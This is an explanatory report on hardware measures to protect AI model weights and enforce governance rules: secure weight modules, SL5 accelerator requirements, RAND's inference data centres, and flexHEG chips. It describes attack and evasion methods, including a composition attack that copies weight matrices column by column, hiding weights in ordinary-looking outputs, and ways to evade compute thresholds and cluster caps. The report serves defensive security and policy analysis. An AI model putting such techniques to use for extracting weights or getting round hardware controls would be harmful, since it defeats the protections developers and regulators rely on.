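A secure weight module (SWM) is a proposed device that would take in prompts and return answers, storing a model's weights and doing all the computation on them inside a sealed, tamper-resistant boundary. It would have no operating system, drivers or hypervisor, all of which share the machine with a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a commercial chip. It would instead use only fixed-function hardware that carries out a short list of permitted requests.

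Gekker and colleagues describe an accelerator built only for inference, the running of a finished model, and only for transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Its instruction set would cover the operations that inference needs and contain no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy weights. The chip would divide its memory in two:

- A write-once store would hold the weights.
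- A separate working area would hold the user's input, the intermediate values and the output.

Weight storage would connect to the chip's working area only through fixed pathways, which would prevent weight data from leaking into that area. The chip would also give each kind of data its own time slots on shared wiring, so that delays in one kind could not reveal anything about another. Hardware checks would reject forged memory addresses and any jump outside the permitted sequence of instructions. An independent integrity monitor would raise a fault if the running chip did anything invalid.

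The enclosure has to withstand an attacker who has the device on a workbench. It would detect intrusion and erase its secrets (zeroization), and it would have to resist attempts to infer the weights from its power use or electromagnetic emissions. Gekker and colleagues say that the US standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, does not explicitly include state attackers in its scope. Someone would therefore have to write a tougher specification for manufacturers to follow.

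#### What the answers give away

An ordinary hardware security module can sign many messages without revealing its key, because cryptographers spent decades designing operations with that property. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that no equivalent work exists for AI inference. A model's answers depend on its weights, so every answer carries some information about them.

The module could limit extraction by returning only a few likely next tokens instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It could also withhold the model's written reasoning, add calibrated noise, or look for query patterns that suggest extraction. All of these measures, except perhaps the last, would also make the model less useful to legitimate users.

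None of them solves the problem of distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on a model's answers. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem for many uses and say developers must address it before the module can deliver its full benefit. The module would also do little to protect the research methods described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who count 44 ways to steal them.

#### Performance and timing

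Nobody has built a secure weight module. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%. They expect the main obstacle to be the design of the accelerator, more than the security features.

The 10% figure has no stated baseline, and the choice of baseline makes a large difference. VentureBeat lists 20 petaflops per GPU for inference on NVIDIA's Blackwell GB300 and 50 on its successor, Rubin. A module that matched the GB300 but arrived when Rubin was on sale would be 60% slower than the best commercial alternative. A small programme building a specialised chip for a few customers would struggle to keep up, though a government protecting its most sensitive models might accept the slower speed.

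Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop. These estimates come from a 2023 book chapter on data protection and encryption, so they predate this design, and they exclude the accelerator inside the module. Gekker and colleagues say only that the complete module is probably several years from production.

### How experts ranked the module

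*AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth and the module eighth among the most important projects in AI security. Researchers from RAND and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) held five scoping interviews and drew up 60 possible projects. They then brought together 14 experts, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, who added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5.

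The researchers converted those scores to a steeper scale before averaging them: 1 became −10, 2 became 0, 3 became 1, 4 became 10 and 5 became 100. Confidential computing averaged 42.73 and the module 35.54. The module originally ranked ninth and moved up when the researchers merged two projects on sharing information.

On this scale, one score of 5 counts as much as ten scores of 4, so a few people can decide the ranking. The individual votes can be worked out from the published averages and spreads. Four of the 11 experts who scored confidential computing gave it a 5, and the other seven gave it a 4. Of the 13 who scored the module, four also gave it a 5, six gave it a 4, two gave it a 3 and one gave it a 2. The gap between the projects therefore comes from the three experts who scored the module below 4.

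Both projects did badly on cost-effectiveness, which the researchers calculated as

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The module scored 0.03 and confidential computing 0.02, compared with 2.29 for a public library of security guidance. Seven other experts estimated the effort, and the researchers counted existing projects from public sources. Because the formula divides by the number of existing projects, a field scores lower when many companies already work in it.

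The ranking is reasonable evidence that informed people consider both projects important. It is not evidence that the module would work, since workshop participants scored a one-line description and the authors wrote the design afterwards. Two of those authors, Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Irregular, also wrote RAND's 2024 report, so the reappearance of that report's idea is not independent support for the idea.

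The module's supporters treat it as compatible with confidential computing. When Irregular announced its design paper with Anthropic, it noted that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both SL4 and SL5. *AI Security Priorities* also advises developers to use the protected chips they can buy now.

### What the SL5 Standard asks of accelerators

A developer might not need an entirely new device if manufacturers improved the accelerators they already sell. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the changes they think necessary. The preliminary draft, dated March 2026, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. The group's technical track has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI developers.

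The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the activation time as three to six months. The draft therefore concentrates on work that developers must start years ahead, such as constructing buildings and influencing chip designs. It is written as additions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST (2026) put the draft on the agenda of a workshop on AI data centres, but has not adopted it as a standard.

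The hardware requirements assume that an attacker may control the host, the server in which the accelerator sits.

| What the accelerator must do | Where commercial chips stand |
|---|---|
| Carry an identity key from manufacture, keep its keys out of the host's reach, and prove its identity and firmware to a remote party | NVIDIA's H100 already has a fused identity key and attestation |
| Block the host from its memory, with the accelerator itself in control of the block | Blackwell depends on a TEE in the main processor for this, according to Thiergart and colleagues |
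| Encrypt all data it sends to other accelerators | Blackwell encrypts traffic between GPUs |
| Resist and detect tampering wherever data is in plaintext, including the compute cores and memory | Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks |
| Run only signed code, and stop an attacker from combining approved operations to leak data | Blackwell's code checks depend on the processor's TEE, and current chips have no defence against harmful combinations |

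Together these would keep the weights encrypted from their origin until they are inside the accelerator. The accelerator would decrypt them only after cutting off the host's access to the relevant memory, and it would encrypt any outgoing result before restoring that access.

VentureBeat reports that Rubin extends encryption to a whole rack, which helps protect the links between chips. This does not by itself give the accelerator control over its own memory or stop someone from opening the package.

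#### Harmless operations in a harmful order

A compromised host may be able to extract a model's weights by combining approved operations, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. For example, a neural network layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W to produce y = Wx, a legitimate operation that every model performs constantly. If the host can set x to 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, y will be an exact copy of one column of W. If it can also call an approved operation that exports y, it can repeat the process until it has the whole matrix, using only programs with valid signatures.

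The accelerator therefore has to control both the operations and their order. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design by Dhar and colleagues for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Ascend-CC does not require the main processor to be trustworthy. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved sequence. A host that tried to export an intermediate result would break the sequence.

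Pattern Labs and Anthropic had outlined a similar arrangement, in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. Ascend-CC shows that researchers can work out such a design for a real family of chips. It does not show that NVIDIA, Google or Amazon could add it to their products without slowing them down, or that it would survive a physical attack.

Developers could also combine many small operations into one larger program, called a fused kernel, and verify that it cannot leak weights. They could do this without the manufacturer's help, but they would have more software to write and check. The draft leaves open whether either method can handle training, fine-tuning and interpretability research, which all need more varied access to the weights than inference does.

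It also leaves open whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. Manufacturers have to include hardware security features before tapeout, when they send a finished design to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that these features take years to develop. An organisation that waits to see which chips are on sale in 2028 will be too late to influence their design.

#### Enclaves around the chips

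Besides relying on accelerators, the draft places every system that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of a network that itself has no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single site. Staff cannot write and run code interactively inside it, because all software must pass testing and be signed first. The racks need electromagnetic shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion.

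Hardware also limits how fast data can leave, as in RAND's SL4 benchmark, but the draft doesn't specify a limit. For a one-terabyte model to take at least a year to leak, the limit could be at most about 32 kilobytes per second. That is 20 times the limit RAND suggested, but it allows only about 8,000 tokens per second across all users. To save capacity, the draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers or processing results inside the enclave. It acknowledges that the method fails if the necessary output is not much smaller than the weights.

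OpenAI argued in 2024 that developers must keep weights online so that users can reach the model. The draft's main use case is a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more for internal research than as a public product. Such a developer could serve customers with a less sensitive model and keep the best one on the isolated network.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

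RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies the purpose-built approach to a whole data centre, which would do nothing but run finished models under SL5 protection. The facility's design, down to the circuits, would include only the features that inference needs.

The design divides the facility into separate parts, which RAND calls realms, so that an attacker who takes over one does not automatically reach the others. For example, a machine that receives outside prompts need not have access to the weights. RAND uses formal methods to verify the rules by which realms exchange data. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a stated property in every possible case, while ordinary testing covers only the cases someone thought to try.

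Data diodes are one-way links. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, so no software can make it carry data backwards. This removes the return channel that carries acknowledgements on a normal connection, which an intruder could otherwise use to control a compromised machine or extract files.

An inference service still has to accept prompts and send answers, so it needs a path in each direction. Weights could be stolen through the outgoing path, because a diode fixes the direction of the data but not its content or quantity. Compromised software inside could hide pieces of the weights in answers that look ordinary. The partitions and verified protocols have to prevent that software from accessing both the weights and the outgoing link. If they failed, a cap on output like the one in the SL5 draft would limit the damage.

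The protection comes with restrictions on connectivity, physical access and software changes. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young had chosen similar restrictions five months earlier for a system that could tolerate delays and run intermittently. It would have fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight control of anything brought in. They compared it to a factory.

This arrangement could work for an intelligence agency that wants a model to analyse a batch of documents, but not for a company with a popular chatbot, which needs constant connections and changes its software often. RAND accepts that the restrictions limit general use and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

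RAND says that such facilities "can be implemented today using proven technologies". Data diodes and formal methods have long records in other high-security systems. But RAND also asks for detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is that the parts are available. Only a working facility under serious attack could show whether those parts, combined around a large AI service, stop a state attacker.

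### Bound to a chip or to a building

The protections that RAND emphasises, such as diodes, partitions and restricted access, work mainly by keeping the weights inside the facility. They do not make a copy useless once it is outside, so they are not hardware binding in the strict sense. A facility could add such binding by encrypting the weights for its own accelerators.

One advantage of this over encryption is that a thief has to get the whole file out of the facility, not just a 32-byte key.

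A facility can also use existing accelerators, because its owner can compensate for some weaknesses of ordinary chips with walls, shielding and guards. RAND can therefore discuss building one now, whereas the secure weight module needs new silicon and the SL5 draft requires manufacturers to change their designs.

The building protects the weights less if the attacker gets inside. RAND's 2024 list of attacks included a military takeover of the site, which would give the attacker physical access to the servers. A working secure weight module would erase itself when someone tried to open it. An ordinary accelerator would have no such defence unless the facility had its own way of destroying the weights in time.

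A developer could also send sealed modules to a customer's premises or another country and check each one by remote attestation before loading any weights. It could not check a building this way, because a distant party has no cryptographic proof that the walls are sound or the guards are honest. For this reason, Gekker and colleagues also mention the module as a possible tool for verifying international agreements.

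The SL5 draft combines the two approaches. Its enclaves confine the weights to one site, and its accelerators would keep them encrypted everywhere except inside the chip. A thief would have to get a large file out of the building and also obtain a key that never leaves the hardware. On paper, this is the strongest of these arrangements, but it is subject to the building's restrictions and can't be fully implemented until the chips are available.

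### Is a simpler device easier to verify?

Supporters of the module expect its simplicity to allow a kind of assurance that commercial chips cannot offer. Gekker and colleagues think that formally verifying a commodity processor is probably impractical, given its billions of transistors and complex internal design, and that an inference accelerator with a small instruction set would be easier to verify.

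Yet they also say that building the module requires putting "effectively a full GPU" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and that this is substantially harder than making an existing HSM, which contains a fairly simple cryptographic chip. A fast accelerator for large models will have billions of transistors whatever its instruction set.

The two statements are compatible if simplicity refers to the commands the device accepts. Much of an AI chip consists of the same arithmetic circuit repeated many times, so an engineer trying to prove that weights cannot escape could concentrate on the control logic and the pathways into and out of those circuits. A device whose only command was "run the whole model on this prompt" would also rule out the matrix attack described earlier, because the host could not choose the input to an individual layer or export its result. On a general-purpose GPU, the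 engineer has to show that no sequence of approved programs can achieve the same effect as that attack.

This is a good reason to expect that the logic of a secure weight module would be easier to verify, but a weaker reason to expect the same of the rest of the device. A proof about a circuit's design does not cover the physical chip's heat, power use and radio emissions, all of which can leak secrets. It also does not show that the factory made the chip as designed. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

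There are also practical reasons why an accelerator is harder to seal than an HSM. It draws far more power, so its enclosure needs openings for electricity and cooling that an attacker cannot use. Large models also usually run across many chips, and the links between them carry data quickly. VentureBeat gives Rubin's link bandwidth as 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, enough to carry a one-terabyte model in under a second. Designers would have to encrypt those links at full speed or put all the connected chips inside one enclosure, closer to a sealed rack than a sealed module.

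The module would also lose some of its simplicity in use. Gekker and colleagues want operators to be able to patch its firmware, replace its keys and diagnose faults without exposing the weights. Each of these functions adds logic to verify, and an attacker could try to subvert the update system. Someone would also have to decide who controls the keys, which in TEE-based systems is usually the hardware manufacturer. A module that could not be updated would avoid some of these problems, but its owner might have to replace it whenever someone found a flaw or model designs changed.

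## Governance chips that limit where weights can run

Secure weight modules and SL5 data centres protect a developer's model from theft. Since 2023, other researchers have proposed that AI hardware should also enforce public rules, such as limits on the size of a training run or on where a model may operate. These designs may have to restrain the owner of the chips, or even the developer. Some designs control only the chip and would let it run any model. Others also encrypt the weights so that only chips that enforce the rules can decrypt them.

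### A leased model with an off-switch

An early prototype kept model weights secret and set conditions on their use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, built it with Mithril Security, a start-up that specialises in secure enclaves, and described it in *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023). In the paper's scenario, an "AI borrower" wants to run a valuable model on its own servers, but the "AI custodian" that owns the model does not trust the borrower with the weights.

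The prototype ran the model in an enclave that used Intel SGX, a feature of Intel server processors that isolates part of a program from the rest of the machine. The enclave enforced three terms:

- The borrower could not read the weights.
- The custodian received trustworthy measurements of how much the borrower used the model.
- The custodian could shut the model down with a switch that the borrower could not remove.

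The institute imagined the United States leasing advanced models to its allies this way, with the allies' data also kept confidential. In the prototype, the custodian is a company or country protecting its property, but a regulator could use the same enclave to impose its own terms.

The institute said the prototype was not ready to deploy because it ran on ordinary processors and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Ordinary processors run large models much more slowly than GPUs. To generate each token for a single user, a computer has to read all the weights of a dense model (one that uses every parameter for every token). A server processor of that period could read about 300 gigabytes per second from memory, so a one-terabyte model would take more than three seconds per token. Sixteen H100 GPUs, enough to hold the model, could together read it in about a fiftieth of a second.

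The SGX enclave does not extend to those GPUs, so a version for frontier models would need accelerators with their own trusted execution environments (TEEs) and encrypted links between them. The H100's confidential mode, however, was designed for one GPU at a time. The prototype showed that software can enforce a lease on someone else's machine, but not that the lease would hold against a borrower able to attack the hardware in a laboratory.

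### Licences, locations and fixed sets

Other researchers wanted to build the controls into accelerators. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, proposes two mechanisms for data-centre chips. With "verification", a chip's user proves a claim about what the chip did, such as how much computation a training run used, with evidence from a TEE. With an "operating licence", a security module on the chip stops it from working unless it has current firmware and a valid licence key. The manufacturer or a regulator renews the key periodically, so a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out.

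Neither mechanism requires encrypted weights. A licence determines whether the chip works, so a licensed chip would run both stolen and purchased models. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS paper, suggested a closer link between chips and models in an interview with *Wired*, saying that protocols could ensure "you can only deploy a model if you've run a particular evaluation" and the model has scored well enough (Knight, 2024, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*). But a developer could avoid such a rule by running an untested model on a chip that does not enforce it. Encrypting the weights so that only compliant chips can decrypt them would prevent this.

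Later work made licences harder to defeat without changing what they control. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which checks for a current authorisation, so an attacker could not unlock the chip by breaking one component.

In January 2024, the same month that CNAS published its proposal, RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper in which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues looked for technical changes that could exempt advanced chips from US export controls. One idea was the "fixed set". As O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), each chip would belong to a preset group, or pod, and could exchange data quickly within the pod but only slowly with anything outside it. Training a frontier model requires fast links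 between many chips, so a buyer could not easily combine several pods into a large training cluster. The fixed set would also slow the transfer of weights out of a pod, but a model trained in one pod could still run in another once copied there.

O'Gara and colleagues also discuss location checks. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area further.

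| Mechanism | What the hardware controls | What a thief can do with copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | Whether a chip works | Run them on any working chip |
| Location check | Where a chip works | Run them on any chip in a permitted place |
| Fixed set | Which chips can exchange data quickly | Run them in any pod with enough memory |
| Weight binding | Which chips can decrypt a particular model | Nothing, unless the thief has an approved chip or the key |

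A designer can combine these mechanisms. For example, the key holder could refuse to release a model's key to a chip that has no licence or is in the wrong country.

### How weight binding became part of flexHEG

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most developed governance design that includes weight binding. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original concept. FlexHEG puts a small secure processor beside an accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and lets authorised parties update the rules that the processor enforces.

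The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (version 1.2, August 2024) lists seven things that regulators could do with such chips, including limiting the size of training runs and requiring tests during training. The last is to require that weights be encrypted so that they work only on "(specific) other flexHEG-capable devices". Because "specific" is in brackets, the permitted devices could be a short list or every flexHEG chip in the world.

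Petrie, Aarne and colleagues worked out both in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (23 August 2024). In the executive summary they say only that exported weights would have to be encrypted, which sounds weaker than the memo, but in the introduction they repeat the memo's wording. Under the more detailed rule in an appendix, if a developer trained a model with more than a set amount of computation, the secure processor would keep the weights on the chip unless they were encrypted so that only other flexHEG chips could decrypt them.

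Under the broader policy, any flexHEG chip could decrypt the model. A developer could release it for anyone to use, while the chips prevented users from modifying the weights without approval or removing the safeguards. This would be a compromise between publishing weights openly and keeping them on the developer's servers. But it would be fragile, because an attacker who extracted the weights from any one chip could publish a readable copy that no later update to the rules could recall.

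Petrie and colleagues expected more use of the narrower policy, in which a company encrypts a model for specific chips that belong to its customers or partners. OpenAI had suggested something similar that spring, but under its proposal the developer would choose to encrypt the weights, while a flexHEG chip could make encryption mandatory.

The interim report also proposed using encryption to relax RAND's fixed-set restriction. A cluster would normally have only a slow connection to the outside, which would make backing up a large model inconvenient. Petrie and colleagues suggested allowing fast backups that only the same cluster could decrypt.

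By April 2025 the designers had made enforcement optional. An owner could choose to use the hardware solely to prove claims about its work, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the overview in a three-part series for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. If someone configured the chips to enforce rules, those rules could include encrypting the weights.

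The overview presents this control of weights as one of flexHEG's unique advantages. Rules on computing power usually affect only the few organisations that train the largest models, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips. If frontier weights could never leave flexHEG hardware in readable form, the rules could also govern how people use the models. The designers also see possible uses in agreements between states.

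Such rules cannot cover every case. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for vulnerabilities. The computation is the same whether the user intends to repair the vulnerabilities or exploit them, so the chip cannot distinguish the two uses.

### Inside a flexHEG device

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the series, explains how engineers might build the system. The system has three main physical parts: the guarantee processor, the interlock and the secure enclosure.

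#### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor runs the code that checks the rules. It needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and hardware for encryption. Petrie and Aarne would also like it to be about as powerful as one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell GPU. It could then rerun random samples of the accelerator's work and check that the results match the computation the developer declared.

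The guarantee processor's design would be open source, so that a company or government could check it for backdoors. Auditors could take apart randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design. A device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when at least two agree. Changes to the rules would need digital signatures from a set number of authorised parties.

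#### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, because a guarantee processor that only monitored the accelerator could report a violation but might not be able to stop it. The interlock can also block or encrypt the accelerator's output. It can treat the accelerator as a black box, so NVIDIA or Google would have to reveal less about how their chips work.

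An interlock must keep up with the traffic through it, which is heaviest close to the chip. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second with nearby GPUs over NVLink (NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs), and 128 gigabytes per second over the link that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock on the network card, because traffic is lightest there and a company other than the chip's designer can supply the card.

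An interlock on the back-end network cards alone would miss the route by which weights normally leave. Petrie and Aarne describe two separate networks outside NVIDIA's NVL72 rack: a back-end network that connects it to other racks, and a front-end network that carries, among other things, saved copies of the weights. Inside the rack, 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink without going through the network cards. To stop readable weights from getting out, the enclosure would probably have to surround the whole rack, with an interlock at every exit.

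#### The secure enclosure

The enclosure protects the other parts from physical tampering. Sensors could detect a break in a conducting mesh around the device or a change in how radio waves travel inside it. A battery would keep the sensors running if someone cut the power.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between tamper-evident enclosures, which show signs of having been opened, and tamper-responsive ones, which react immediately. A tamper-responsive enclosure could erase the keys, or destroy the accelerator by overloading its circuits or igniting a thin layer of reactive material. Tamper evidence may be enough to verify how a country uses its chips, since an inspector can discover the damage later. It is not enough to protect weights, because the thief will already have them by then. A thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a model, while an owner trying to escape a licensing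 scheme might have to modify thousands or millions of chips.

Petrie and Aarne's development plan prioritizes tamper evidence over tamper resistance because they expect companies to develop tamper resistance anyway to protect their weights. The first flexHEG devices might therefore be good enough to verify a training run but not to stop a physical attacker from taking the model.

A strong enclosure may also be hard to build. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues said it was unclear whether states could break the best available enclosures. A year later Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, though the cost per device was unknown. Cooling is one difficulty, since an accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat. According to calculations in the interim report, even a copper wall two centimetres thick would make a 700-watt chip 42°C hotter than the wall's outer surface.

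Accelerators also break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians could not open a sealed rack to replace a faulty GPU without undermining the rack's security. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, or sealing each accelerator separately so that technicians can replace the whole unit.

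### Forming an encrypted cluster

A large model runs on many devices, so its weights have to travel between enclosures. Petrie and Aarne propose a procedure that sets up encrypted links before work begins:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, and identifies each by a unique number.
2. Each guarantee processor works out from this plan which devices it will send data to.
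3. It obtains their public keys. It can look them up in a local table, or ask an outside governance system to approve the connections and supply the keys.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption engine on its outgoing link.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and, if the rules require it, check that they have permission to communicate with the sender.
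7. They load the session key into the engine on their incoming link, which can then decrypt the sender's data.

The slow public-key operations happen only during the setup. After that, each device uses AES-GCM, the encryption method described earlier for stored weights. Petrie and Aarne estimate its cost as a share of an H100's computing power:

share = (bytes per second × operations per byte) / (chip's operations per second)

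Encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. By this rough estimate, encrypting all the NVLink traffic would use about 3% of the chip's computing capacity, and encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would use about 11%. Dedicated circuits could do the work instead, but they would need some space and power.

To save effort, each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients. An attacker who compromises one device can therefore read everything its senders transmit with those keys, including data meant for other devices. In a cluster that is transferring weights, that could be a large part of the model.

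O'Gara and colleagues propose using the same kind of encryption to limit cluster size. A chip without the right key cannot decrypt data from neighbouring chips, so whoever supplies the keys can decide how many chips work together. A regulator could raise the cap for a trusted developer and lower it for others. The encryption would also protect weights from anyone tapping the cables.

O'Gara and colleagues expect confidential computing across several GPUs to need this encryption anyway, and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs already have it, so the idea is cheaper than it first appears. However, cloud customers want to control the keys themselves, and a governance scheme may give that control to someone else.

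O'Gara and colleagues also describe ways around the cap. An owner could tamper with a few chips and use them as a bridge to pass training updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Better methods of training over slow connections would make this easier.

### Following a model from one cluster to another

A developer might train a one-terabyte model on one flexHEG cluster and want to run it for customers on another. The interim report gives the rule for exporting weights, and the technical report describes most of the mechanism.

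During training, each interlock keeps a list of the accelerators whose work could have influenced the data it holds, and how many operations each has performed. When an accelerator sends data, it sends this list first. The recipient adds any new accelerators and keeps the higher count for those already listed. Listing accelerators separately avoids counting the same work twice when data goes back and forth. Even with a million accelerators, the list would take about 30 megabytes.

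When training ends, each accelerator holds part of the model. When the developer asks to export it, the guarantee processors add up the operations. If the total is below the threshold, the developer can export the weights unencrypted. If it is above, the processors look up the public keys of the devices in the second cluster and check that the rules allow those devices to receive the model. They then encrypt the weights and seal the key for those devices.

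The encrypted weights can now be sent over any network or stored on any disk. Petrie and Aarne designed their procedure for live connections, so storing a model would require a small addition to keep the sealed keys with the file. At the second cluster, the guarantee processors open the keys and the interlocks decrypt the weights on their way into the accelerators. The receiving devices can also require proof that the model has passed certain tests before they run it. They apply the same export rule, so the weights cannot leave the second cluster in readable form either.

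Once the weights cross the threshold, they are readable only inside the enclosures, so the developer never has a plaintext copy that it would otherwise have to protect or destroy after training. This closes one of the largest gaps in weight binding, but it also prevents the developer from freely moving its own weights to other hardware.

A developer could evade the threshold by stopping training just below it, exporting the readable weights, and bringing them back into the cluster disguised as training data, which would restart the count from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock record a hash of all incoming data and accept large amounts only if an auditor has inspected them or enough time has passed. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, reaching 10^27 operations this way would take at least 30 months.

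A fixed threshold would also become less useful as developers found ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Petrie and colleagues therefore advise setting thresholds conservatively. A lower threshold would cover a larger share of dangerous models, but also more harmless ones.

### Surveillance and abuse of the rules

A chip that checks what its owner does could be used for surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use badly designed mechanisms to invade people's privacy and suppress legitimate activities. Companies may also fear that the hardware will expose their trade secrets.

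Petrie and colleagues reply in the interim report that flexHEG would apply to powerful data-centre chips, not to personal devices. The chip would check rules locally, send nothing out without the owner's knowledge, and could work offline. They add that a determined government could already achieve much the same result by allowing only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips and ordering them to monitor their customers.

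The design offers more privacy than sending inspectors to read a developer's code. But the argument that governments already have this power is less reassuring, because flexHEG would make it easier to use. Monitoring customers through cloud companies takes staff and cooperation, while a rule in firmware could reach every chip at the next update. The procedure for forming clusters can also require an outside body to approve each connection. The owner would know about the reporting but could not start work without it.

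The party that writes the rules might also abuse them, for example by banning a competitor's methods or cutting off a country's access to a model. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, or using the chips only for verification, with no power to block anything.

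Another safeguard is a permanent baseline, a minimal set of rules that owners could always return to. These rules might limit only the size of a cluster. An owner who objected to a new rule could refuse the update and continue with the baseline.

The baseline would be less helpful to someone who depends on encrypted weights. If researchers found a security flaw in that firmware version, nobody could force owners to replace it, and an attacker could return to it to extract a model. The interim report suggests that up-to-date devices could refuse to send frontier models to outdated ones. That would protect the weights, but an owner who used the baseline to escape an abusive rule would lose access to new models, so whoever decides which firmware counts as current would still have considerable power over the owner.

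### Who would pay for the engineering

Petrie and Aarne think flexHEG should add no more than about 1% or 2% to the cost of a data centre in normal circumstances. They would accept 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. These figures are design targets, not estimates of a finished device's cost.

The proposed development programme would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Its four projects cover the enclosure, the guarantee processor, a way to record what accelerators compute, and software to check those records against the rules. The projects would take an estimated 40 to 90 person-years in total, not counting the work of combining them. If the parts were easy to add to existing data centres, they could be deployed within two to four years. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for chip designers to include them in new products.

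The 2024 memo set a target of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, and Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies were planning. CNAS had estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make its simpler mechanisms secure enough. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that some readers will find flexHEG excessive and others will think it would come too late. They reply that better chip security would be useful even if nobody completed the full design.

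Some proponents expected much of the early demand for the hardware to come from companies protecting their models and from US export controls. In January 2025 the US government published a framework that would have required certain foreign data centres to protect the weights of frontier models. In May it announced that it would rescind the framework, which removed one reason for companies to pay for the hardware.

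An essay from the American think tank IFP calls for a publicly backed three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype. One attraction of the technology is that companies could export chips together with models that run only on those chips. The essay's author also worked on the flexHEG reports, so it is not an independent endorsement. The essay argues that companies are unlikely to develop this technology on their own, especially in time for the data centres of the next few years. Yet Petrie and Aarne's plan relies on companies to develop the tamper resistance that weight binding needs, so a public programme that followed it could produce a working guarantee processor without an enclosure strong enough to keep the weights inside.

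## Locked weights in proposals for international agreements

FlexHEG's designers hoped that states would one day use the chips to keep agreements with each other. Locking model weights is harder in that setting than in a company's data centre. A developer that encrypts its weights against thieves has good reason to do it properly, but a state that has promised not to use a dangerous model may want to keep a readable copy for itself. The state may also own the chips, employ the engineers and have years to open the hardware in private. The lock therefore has to withstand attacks by its owner, and a rival has to be able to verify that it does without seeing the weights.

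Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls the two sides of an agreement the Prover and the Verifier. Unlike a thief, the Prover is a "covert adversary", meaning it might gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. Good evidence can therefore deter a state from cheating even where the hardware is imperfect. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that states are more likely to make agreements about rules they can reliably verify.

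The rival must also trust the lock itself. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the flexHEG series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They expect some states to accept only a design they helped create. Blocs that cannot work together could each build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give each a motive to build enclosures the other cannot open. Aarne and Petrie advise against having each bloc build the other's rule-checking processors, because one bloc could use a hidden flaw to restrict the other's chips.

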